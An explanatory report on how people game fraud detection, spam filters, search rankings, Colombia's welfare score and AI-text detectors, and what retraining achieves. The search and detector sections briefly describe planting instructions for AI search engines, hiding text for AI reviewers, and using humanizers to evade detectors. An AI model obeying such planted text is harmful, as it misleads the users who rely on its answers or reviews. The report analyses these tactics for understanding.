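The value of fraudulent payments in the European Economic Area rose by 17 per cent in 2024, from about €3.5 billion to €4.2 billion, according to the European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*. Fraud stayed at about 0.002 per cent of the value of all payments.

Part of that stability comes from rounding, since a rate that rose from 0.0016 to 0.0024 per cent would still appear as 0.002. Bank transfers also make up most of the total, and many are large payments between companies, so the overall rate is a poor measure of the risk to an ordinary shopper.

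| Kind of payment | Fraud in 2024 | Change from 2023 | Fraud rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank transfers | €2.5 billion | +24% | 0.1 basis points |
| Cards | €1.3 billion | +4% | 3.3 basis points |
| Direct debits, cash withdrawals and electronic money | €0.35 billion | +26% | 0.1 to 1.8 basis points |

Summaries of these figures often disagree, probably because a press release from the EBA (2025) gives losses instead of the value of fraudulent payments. Losses from transfer fraud rose by only 16 per cent, to €2.2 billion, while losses from card fraud rose by 29 per cent, to €1.33 billion. The same two institutions therefore report that card fraud rose by 4 per cent when measured by value and by 29 per cent when measured by losses.

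Most of the growth came from fraudsters who tricked people into sending the money themselves. This kind of fraud rose from 65 to 74 per cent of the value of all transfer fraud in one year. It grew from about €1.3 billion to €1.9 billion. All other transfer fraud fell slightly, from about €0.7 billion to €0.65 billion.

The change followed a new defence, *strong customer authentication*, which European law has required for many electronic payments since 2020. Customers must prove who they are in two independent ways, such as with a password and a code sent to their phone. For remote payments, the code must also be tied to the amount and the recipient, so a thief who intercepts it cannot use it to pay someone else. These checks don't help when the real customer approves a payment to a scammer.

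The EBA concludes that strong authentication still works against the kinds of fraud that were common when the law came in, but that newer kinds need other defences. Its main evidence is that the fraud rate on cards is 17 times as high when the recipient is outside the European Economic Area, where the law does not apply. Payments abroad probably differ in other ways that affect fraud. Bank transfers with strong authentication, however, have a higher fraud rate than those without. The EBA and ECB think this is because banks use it more for large or risky transfers. If so, neither comparison isolates the effect of authentication.

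These figures cover only three years, and later corrections can be larger than the year-to-year changes. The Paypers' *The ECB and EBA report reveals EUR 4.3 billion in fraud payments* (2024), which describes the previous edition, gave the total for 2022 as €4.3 billion. The new edition gives it as €3.4 billion. The €0.9 billion difference exceeds the increase from 2023 to 2024, so comparing totals from different editions could make a rise look like a fall.

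### Britain's longer record

UK Finance separates *unauthorised* fraud, in which a criminal makes the payment, from *authorised* fraud, in which a criminal tricks the customer into making it.

| Losses (£ million) | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised | 783.8 | 730.4 | 726.9 | 708.7 | 744.2 | 703.4 |
| Authorised | 420.7 | 583.2 | 485.2 | 459.7 | 484.0 | 576.4 |

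In 2025, unauthorised losses fell by 5 per cent and authorised losses rose by 19 per cent. Banks stopped £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud, or 70p of every £1 that criminals tried to steal. That figure depends on banks' judgement about payments that never went through, so it is harder to check than the losses.

The figures for cards go back further, and they show how much depends on the choice of measure.

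| UK card fraud | 2016 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Losses | £618 million | £595 million |
| Losses as a share of card spending | 8.4 basis points | 5.7 basis points |
| Number of cards defrauded | 1.8 million | 3.8 million |
| Average loss per card | £339 | £158 |
| Fraud that banks stopped | £986 million | £1,333 million |
| Share of attempted fraud that banks stopped | 61% | 69% |

Total losses hardly changed in nine years, and their share of card spending fell by about a third. Meanwhile, the number of defrauded cards doubled, and the value of attempted fraud, counting both what criminals stole and what banks stopped, rose by a fifth. (The decline was fairly smooth apart from a fall to 7.0 basis points in 2018, which is probably an error. Losses peaked that year, and a rate of 7.0 would mean that card spending had jumped by two-fifths and then dropped by almost a quarter.)

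Criminals' tactics changed as well. Counterfeit card fraud has been falling since 2008, which UK Finance attributes to chips, first in Britain and then abroad. It cost £4.7 million in 2025, against £423.5 million for remote purchases with stolen card details. Banks began to confirm online purchases by sending customers a one-time passcode, and criminals then began to talk customers into revealing the codes. They use a code to make a purchase or to add the victim's card to a digital wallet on their own phone. UK Finance thinks the codes have still helped by reducing the average loss.

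Authorised fraud shifted in a similar way. In some scams, the customer means to pay a real person or company, but a criminal diverts the money, for example by sending a house buyer false bank details for their solicitor. Banks can often catch this by checking whether the payee's name matches the account. These scams made up more than half of authorised losses in 2020 and less than a quarter in 2025. In other scams, the customer pays the person they meant to pay, but the investment or romance is fake. A name check can't detect this, and losses from these scams rose by 35 per cent in 2025, to £437 million.

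Investment scammers often start with small payments, which don't look unusual, and work up to larger ones. A romance scam involves almost ten payments on average. Fraudsters who targeted AT&T similarly kept their first calls short. Retraining a bank's model on larger payments would not catch the early ones, and by the time the payments grow, the model may already classify the scammer as a regular payee.

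The increase in 2025 may partly reflect better reporting. Some of the scams began in earlier years. Since October 2024, banks have also had to refund most victims of authorised fraud on domestic transfers, which gives people more reason to report it.

### Why the records cannot isolate retraining

All these countries changed their models while other things were changing too. In the United States, the move to chips and the new liability rules were a single policy. The card networks dropped signatures in 2018, petrol stations got until 2020 to accept chips, and then the pandemic moved much shopping online. European countries introduced strong authentication in 2020 as well. British banks' losses from online and telephone banking have fallen partly because customers use those channels less. None of the published series records how often banks retrained their models, so it is impossible to match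 changes in fraud to changes in the models.

Displacement makes it misleading to compare fraud at banks that retrain their models every week with fraud at banks that retrain once a year. Suppose two banks each lose £100 million a year. One starts to retrain weekly and its losses fall to £60 million, but some of its fraudsters move to the other bank, whose losses rise to £130 million. A researcher comparing the two banks would conclude that retraining prevents £70 million of fraud, but total losses have fallen by only £10 million. To measure the full effect, the researcher would need to follow fraud across every bank and every kind of payment that fraudsters could move to.

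Fraudsters in the United States may have been moving to small banks with weaker defences. A study by the debit network Pulse, which Hayashi cites, found that the average bank's rate of remote debit card fraud rose from 26.1 basis points in 2019 to 41.6 in 2023, a much steeper rise than in the national rate. The study gives every bank equal weight, so small banks count for far more in it than in the national figures. However, it covers only the banks that took part.

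The published records also leave out most of what the two sides spend. They include money stolen and money saved, but not what banks spend on analysts and software, or the time honest customers lose when a bank blocks their payments by mistake. Figures for criminals' spending are even harder to find.

### Is AI speeding up fraud?

Much of the evidence that AI is making payment fraud worse comes from companies that sell protection against it. Two of them, BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, write in their foreword to UK Finance's report that criminals use AI to personalize and automate attacks, impersonate people convincingly, and get past identity checks with faked faces when opening accounts. They also predict that AI agents will probably be the next big boost for criminals.

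The foreword's numbers do not measure any of this. BioCatch reports that scam attempts at nine British financial institutions rose by 62 per cent in 2025 and attempts to steal people's details through fake messages rose by 140 per cent. It attributes the rise in scam attempts to criminals manipulating people more, which they can do with or without AI. Fraud with stolen devices also more than doubled, which is little evidence of AI use. The foreword does not explain how BioCatch counts an attempt, and a product that gets better at spotting attempts will report more of them even if criminals do nothing new.

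UK Finance's own figures show a much smaller rise of 7 per cent in cases of authorised fraud. Both numbers could be right if banks stopped a larger share of the attempts. UK Finance sorts authorised fraud by the criminal's story, such as a romance or an investment, while the EBA and ECB sort fraud by who gave the payment order. Neither system has a category for fraud involving AI, so the figures could not show even a large effect from it.

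The timing of changes in card fraud offers a little more evidence. If each attempt takes less work with AI, criminals should make more attempts and accept a smaller gain from each. The number of British cards defrauded through remote purchases did rise by half between 2023 and 2025, from 2.1 million to 3.2 million, and the average loss fell. But the number rose just as sharply in 2018 alone, from 1.4 million to 2.1 million, well before criminals had chatbots to write their messages, so they had other ways to work at scale. UK Finance attributes the recent rise to criminals persuading more customers to hand over their passcodes. AI may be helping them do that, but nobody can say how much unless banks record how each criminal reached the victim and whether the voice or text was machine-made.

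## Case histories: spam, search, welfare scores and AI-text detection

Spam filtering is better documented than fraud detection, because archives keep the messages and anyone can run old versions of an open-source filter on mail from any year. Web search, a Colombian poverty score and detectors of AI-written text are less completely documented, but they differ greatly in how hard they are to game.

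### Email spam

The first spam filters looked for fixed signs of spam, and Fawcett (2003), in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, described how spammers got around them. Early spam had predictable subject lines, such as "MAKE MONEY FAST!", which were easy to block. When filters began to scan message bodies for words like "viagra", spammers put punctuation inside the words or split them with invisible formatting code. Filters then stripped out the extra characters and counted them as further evidence of spam. Spammers also padded their messages with ordinary English words to mislead filters that weigh each word statistically.

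Fawcett expected spammers to find a way around every new filter eventually, but much of the change in spam had nothing to do with filters. Words from a scam about Nigerian bank accounts surged in a single week of spring 2002, and "christmas" surged at the end of the year. In April 2003, spammers sent large numbers of advertisements for playing cards showing Iraq's most wanted men, and the campaign soon died down. A filter would have needed retraining to keep up with these changes even if no spammer had tried to evade it.

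In 2006, Calton Pu and Steve Webb studied which spammers' tricks lasted by applying 495 tests from SpamAssassin, an open-source filter, to an archive with an average of nearly 39,000 spam messages a month. Each test checks for one sign of spam, and the filter labels a message as spam if its total score passes a threshold. According to Irwin and Friedman's *Spam Construction Trends*, 48 per cent of the tests detected tricks that died out, 13 per cent detected tricks that persisted, and the rest showed no simple pattern.

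Irwin and Friedman repeated Pu and Webb's study on 169,274 messages from 2003 to 2007. They classed 51 per cent of tricks as extinct and 31 per cent as persistent. Pu and Webb had not published their exact definitions, so Irwin and Friedman wrote their own, which counted a trick as extinct even if it had never appeared in their sample. The share that died out was therefore probably lower than 51 per cent.

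*Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution* (Guerra, Guedes and colleagues, 2010) tested six releases of the SpamAssassin filter, dating from 2002 to 2009, on 2.2 million spam messages from 1998 to 2010. The rules introduced in each release became less effective after it came out, except for those in the newest release, which spammers had had little time to react to. The January 2007 release had the best set of rules for more than 65 per cent of the spam sent in 2006, but for less than 30 per cent of that sent in 2007.

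Guerra and colleagues conclude that spammers notice when a filter detects their tactics and start to drop them. Some of this decline would have happened anyway. Developers write rules for spam they have already seen, so if spam changes for any reason, the rules will fit older spam best. For example, spammers began to abandon the trick of hiding words with formatting code at the end of 2003, but SpamAssassin had no rules against it until June 2004. Other filters may have blocked the trick earlier, or spammers may have had other reasons to drop it.

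Some tricks became more common after SpamAssassin began to detect them.

| Sign of spam | Share of spam before the rule | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty Outlook message number | 23% | 1% |
| Invalid date | 23% | 4% |
| Subject line all in capitals | 13% | 1% |
| Illegal characters in the subject line | 1% | 5% |
| Sending computer has a temporary internet address | 1% | 7% |

A spammer can correct a date or stop using capitals by changing the sending software once. Changing the computers that send the mail is harder. Half of the ten persistent signs that Guerra and colleagues list concern how the sending computer identifies itself, and by then many spammers were using networks of hijacked computers. A sign can also persist because it contributes only part of the total score, so a message may show that sign and still get through.

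SpamAssassin's 2002 release had 655 rules. Over the next five releases, the developers added 1,088 rules and removed 1,268, which left 475 in 2009. These counts exclude the filter's statistical component and its blacklists. Removing old rules has a risk. In 2010, the share of spam that the 2007 release detected best was rising again, and Guerra and colleagues suspect that spammers had returned to a tactic that the 2009 release detected poorly. Other spammers had never updated their methods. About a fifth of the spam in 2010 was of a type that every release since 2002 could usually detect.

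Spam makes up a smaller share of email than it did in the 2000s. Kaspersky's *Spam and phishing in 2025* reported that 43 per cent of email in the Russian part of the internet was spam that year, and 45 per cent worldwide. In 2006, Kaspersky had put the Russian figure at 70 to 80 per cent. The falling share does not mean that spammers are giving up. In *Is Email Business Dying?*, Wang, Irani and Pu studied fifteen years of archived messages and concluded that the spam business was becoming more erratic, not dying.

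Little of this spam reaches people with a good filter. Gmail blocks more than 99.9 per cent of spam, phishing and malware, and nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day, according to Kumaran's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (2023). If so, at most about 15 million get through each day. The blocking figures come from Google, which can count a missed message only if it later learns that the message was spam.

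The error rate that users experience depends heavily on which spam filter they have. In an independent test in May 2026, Răileanu and Luca sent 97,781 spam messages and 1,177 legitimate ones through eleven filters (*VBSpam email security comparative review*, 2026). Eight commercial products caught about 99.9 per cent of the spam and blocked none of the legitimate mail. With so few legitimate messages, a product that wrongly blocks one in 400 could still have blocked none by luck. The free filter Rspamd caught only 68 per cent of the spam and blocked 3.3 per cent of the legitimate mail.

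It is hard to tell from such tests whether filters have improved over the years. Virus Bulletin's *VBSpam comparative review* (2010), an early round of the same series, warns that a catch rate of 98 per cent in one test may not mean the same as 98 per cent in another. Changes over a few months are easier to interpret. In 2012, many products missed twice as much spam as in previous months, according to iTnews' *Spam filters less effective, report says*. Virus Bulletin (2012) reported that catch rates had recovered by November.

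Email providers have also changed the rules for sending mail. In 2022, Gmail began to require some form of authentication, which proves that a message comes from the sender it names. The number of unauthenticated messages reaching its users fell by 75 per cent. Since February 2024, Gmail has also required anyone who sends at least 5,000 messages a day to its accounts to make it easy to unsubscribe. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* describes stricter enforcement from November 2025.

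Some attackers now send their messages through organizations that pass these checks. In the 2026 test, one fake warning about a suspended web address arrived as a genuine notification from Jira, a widely used service for tracking work requests. A fake purchase order came from a Microsoft 365 business account that had probably been hijacked. Virus Bulletin's test director already suspected in 2012 that spammers were making more use of hijacked legitimate systems. This tactic takes more work than inventing a sender's name, because the attacker first has to break into an account or find a trusted service to exploit.

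### Web search

Early search engines ranked pages with PageRank, an algorithm that ranks a page higher when more pages link to it and gives more weight to links from pages that are themselves well linked. Website owners responded by buying and swapping links, or by building sites only to link to other sites. *Misinformation Resilient Search Rankings with Webgraph-based Interventions* (2024) describes link schemes as probably the most common tactic that search engines prohibit. It values the search optimization industry at $80 billion, and cites a study of more than 250,000 search results in which 58 per cent were certainly optimized.

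Some kinds of search engine optimization improve a page for its readers. In 2011, Google released Panda, its first major publicly announced ranking update, according to *The enshittification of online search?* (2025). One later update favoured sites that work well on phones. Owners who respond by making their pages easier to read on a phone are improving them, but rewording pages after an update to match what the new algorithm seems to rank highly is more likely to be gaming.

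The best-known study of how search results change over time is *A Longitudinal Investigation of SEO Spam in Search Engines*, by Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024). From October 2022 to September 2023, they ran 7,392 product-review searches every two weeks on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo. 404 Media's *Google Search Really Has Gotten Worse, Researchers Find* reports that most of the high-ranking reviews used affiliate marketing, in which a site earns a commission when a reader buys the product, and that a significant number were outright spam. The study found that ranking updates had "a noticeable but short-lived effect" (quoted by Search Engine Roundtable).

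The error rate seems to rise and fall in a cycle, as an update removes spam and spammers then adapt. Google told Fortune (2024) that the study covered only product reviews and did not reflect the overall quality of its search results. That objection is fair, because commissions give people an unusually strong reason to game product searches. Eleven months is also too short to show whether each cycle leaves the results better or worse than the last.

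*Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025) found that Google's search results changed a lot while the average quality of the sites changed little. Only 35.7 per cent of the pages that Google returned for a search in October 2023 appeared again when researchers repeated it the following March. Google completed three general updates and two spam updates during the study. The updates may have achieved little, or they may have removed about as much spam as people were adding. To tell which, researchers would need to know how the results would have looked without the updates.

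Search engines now also write answers with AI, and website owners try to get cited in them. Some publish "best of" lists that favour their own products, or plant instructions that tell the AI to remember a site as an authority. An industry called generative engine optimization offers to get brands mentioned. Early in 2026, a BBC journalist used such tricks to get Google's AI search to rank him as the best hot-dog-eating technology journalist, according to The Verge Today's *Google ai search spam policy* (2026). Presumably few other pages covered that subject, so his success is weak evidence of how easily a company could influence an answer about, say, the best mortgage.

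On 15 May 2026, Google expanded its definition of spam to include attempts to manipulate its AI answers. PPC Land (2026) points out that the change extended existing rules and added no new ones. Google can lower an offending site's ranking or remove it from the results. If a site is removed, the owner loses everything invested in it, so the threat of removal may deter people more than an algorithm that just ignores the trick.

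Google may also be making it harder for optimizers to learn how its rankings respond to them. They use rank trackers, programs that repeatedly run searches and record where each site appears. *User First Intelligence* (2026) cites trade press reports that Google has served altered results to suspected trackers since September 2026. The search-data company Ahrefs estimates that this affects 5 to 20 per cent of the pages trackers collect, depending on the provider. Researchers who collect results automatically could receive altered pages too, so future studies of search quality may be less reliable.

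### Colombia's poverty score

In the early 1990s, Colombia's government began using a score to decide who should receive welfare. Interviewers asked families about their housing, utilities, education, income and household members, and a formula turned the answers into a number from 0 (poorest) to 100. In towns and cities, people with a score of 47 or less could get subsidized health insurance. The central government supplied the questionnaire and the software, but each municipality ran its own interviews and processed the answers.

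Camacho and Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, describe how manipulation of a welfare eligibility score changed over time. At first, many people thought an interview was enough to qualify, and some local politicians held unusually large numbers of interviews just before elections. Some time after July 1997, the central government gave local officials the formula in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998, many more people scored just below the eligibility line than just above it, and the gap grew until the census ended in 2003.

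The data cover about 18 million people in urban areas, and Camacho and Conover describe them in detail in an earlier working paper (2010). They recalculated the scores from the recorded answers and found that most matched the recorded scores, so anyone who cheated had usually changed the answers and let the software work out the score. They then looked for places where an unusually large share of the families interviewed in the same month had almost identical answers.

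This search flagged about 415,000 people, or 2.3 per cent of the total. Of these, 97 per cent scored below 47, compared with about half of people in a 1993 national survey. Interviewers recorded 91 per cent of them after 1997. One municipality reported interviewing about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods in a single day, and all of them scored 31. The method would miss officials who varied the false answers, so the true number could be much higher.

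Other explanations fit the data less well. If a recession had pushed families below the line, ordinary household surveys, which gave nobody a reason to cheat, should have shown a similar jump at 47. Camacho and Conover found none in surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003. The jump in the official scores was also larger where elections for mayor were closer, which fits their theory that politicians were lowering scores to win votes. Families may have cheated as well, and some were said to have hidden possessions or borrowed children for the interview.

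In most strategic classification models, bigger changes to features are harder to make. This is true of a family that has to hide its television and refrigerator, but an official who invents a whole questionnaire can produce a score of 31 as easily as one of 46. A stricter cut-off, the usual remedy in the theory, would have excluded honest families just above the new line and done little to stop these officials.

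The government kept the same formula for years while manipulation grew, so this was not a retraining loop. The closest the government came to retraining was replacing the first census with a second. Camacho and Conover cite a 2008 study by Bottia and colleagues that found individuals manipulating the second census too. The redesign did not end manipulation, but we can't tell from that finding alone whether it reduced manipulation or whether officials had stopped taking part.

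### Detectors of AI-written text

Universities, journals and conferences use detectors to identify text written by AI. Many detectors measure how easily a language model can predict each word, because AI-written text tends to be more predictable than human writing. Users responded with *humanizers*, tools that rewrite AI text so that detectors will classify it as human. One of these, Undetectable AI, claimed more than 22 million users in March 2026. The company refunds the cost if a detector still flags the rewritten text, and it sells its own detector.

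*Evaluating the Performance of AI Text Detectors, Few-Shot and Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) tested three detectors on text from the Chinese model DeepSeek after a tool had either paraphrased or humanized it.

| Detector | Text detected after ordinary paraphrasing | Text detected after humanizing |
|---|---|---|
| Copyleaks | 81% | 71% |
| QuillBot | 84% | 58% |
| GPTZero | 82% | 52% |

Detectors did much worse in a later test. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), GPTZero and another leading detector, Pangram, each missed more than 96 per cent of AI rewrites after Undetectable AI had humanized them. The two tests used different texts and tools, so the difference in their results does not measure how fast humanizers improved.

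The same 2026 study tested the detectors on original abstracts of papers from 2023 to 2025. Pangram flagged 14.9 per cent of them as AI-written and GPTZero flagged 8.9 per cent, although detectors are marketed as having false-positive rates below 1 per cent. Chatbots were already popular in those years, so some of the abstracts may have been written with AI, and the actual false-positive rates could be lower. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) avoids this problem by using peer reviews from 2013 to 2015, before such chatbots existed.

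When cheaters use humanizers, even a detector with a low false-positive rate can accuse more innocent students than cheaters. Suppose students hand in 1,000 essays, 100 of them AI-written and humanized, and the detector misses 96 per cent of those 100. It catches four cheaters. If it wrongly flags 1 per cent of the 900 honest essays, it also accuses nine innocent students. If it flags 8.9 per cent, it accuses 80.

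A natural response is to train the detector on rewritten text. RADAR, for example, was trained against a model that rewrote AI text to evade detection. *Humanized but Still True?* (2026) compared RADAR and four other detectors on human text and on AI-style rewrites by current models. The score was how often a detector rated a random AI text as more likely to be AI-written than a random human text, so guessing would score 0.5. Only one of the five scored above 0.8, and it was not RADAR. But RADAR had not been trained on rewrites by those models, so regular retraining on output from the latest tools might still work. None of these tests follows a detector through several rounds of retraining.

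Retraining is harder for AI-text detectors than for spam filters. Spammers have to include an offer and some way for the reader to respond, which a filter can learn to detect, but humanized text only has to read like something a person might have written. *Humanized but Still True?* also checked whether facts such as names and numbers survived the rewriting, and found no reliable sign that the tools best at evading detectors lost more of them. If better evasion doesn't make the text less accurate, users have little reason to settle for a less evasive tool. As rewritten text gets closer to human writing, a detector can catch more of it only by wrongly flagging more people who wrote their own text.

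Some authors and job applicants have instead put hidden text in their documents for AI reviewers to read. An institution can ban this outright, because honest applicants have little reason to do it. A rule about AI writing is harder to enforce if it allows some help. For example, if peer reviewers may polish their own reviews with AI, a detector has to accept a polished human review and reject a fully AI-written one disguised by a humanizer.

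### Costs, feedback and rules outside the model

The four cases differ in how hard it is for people to adapt, how quickly they find out whether adapting worked, and what the operator can do besides changing the model.

| | Cost of adapting | How users learn the outcome | Operator's other options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email spam | Low for wording, higher for trusted accounts | Test messages to their own inboxes | Require senders to authenticate |
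| Web search | Moderate, for links and pages | Rank trackers, over days or months | Remove sites, mislead trackers |
| Colombian score | Very low for officials | At once, from the formula | Audit interviews, take data entry away from municipalities |
| AI-text detection | A small fee and a few minutes | At once, if they can run the detector themselves | Supervise the writing, question the author |

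The operators also learn at very different speeds. People who receive spam can report it within minutes, which gives an email provider a constant supply of new labels. A student can check a humanized essay against the current detector before handing it in, and the university may never find out that it was AI-written, so it gets almost no labels from the students who fooled the detector. Frequent retraining will not help much without a separate source of reliable labels, such as essays that students wrote under supervision.

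Rules outside the model work best when they make the whole approach harder. Authentication made email attackers depend on accounts and services that they could not create for free, though it didn't stop the attacks. A university could likewise make cheating harder by questioning students about their essays, since a humanizer cannot answer for them. But this takes teachers' time, which universities often use detectors to save.

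### Cases that leave no record

Histories like these over-represent systems that stayed in use, because abandoned ones leave few records. An employer that drops a hiring model after applicants learn to game it has little reason to publish its error rates, so competitors may repeat the mistake. Fawcett noted in 2003 that he knew of no public data set of real fraudulent transactions, since most companies don't release customer records. Spam became a popular research subject partly because anyone could collect it.

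Even a successful system's records can be selective. The makers of half the products in the 2026 spam test chose to keep their results private. If those products did worse than the published ones, the average filter misses more spam than the published scores suggest. The lowest published score was for free software, whose developers may be harmed less by a bad result than a company selling a filter.

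The spam archives also have gaps. Guerra and colleagues could observe a trick only if someone had written a SpamAssassin rule for it, and the developers mostly wrote rules for kinds of spam that made up at least 10 per cent of the total. Rare tricks are therefore likely to be missing, including any that spammers used sparingly because they worked so well. The study also left out blacklists of known spammers, because nobody had kept all the old versions. Those lists were an important part of the real filters, so the archive cannot fully show what spammers were responding to.
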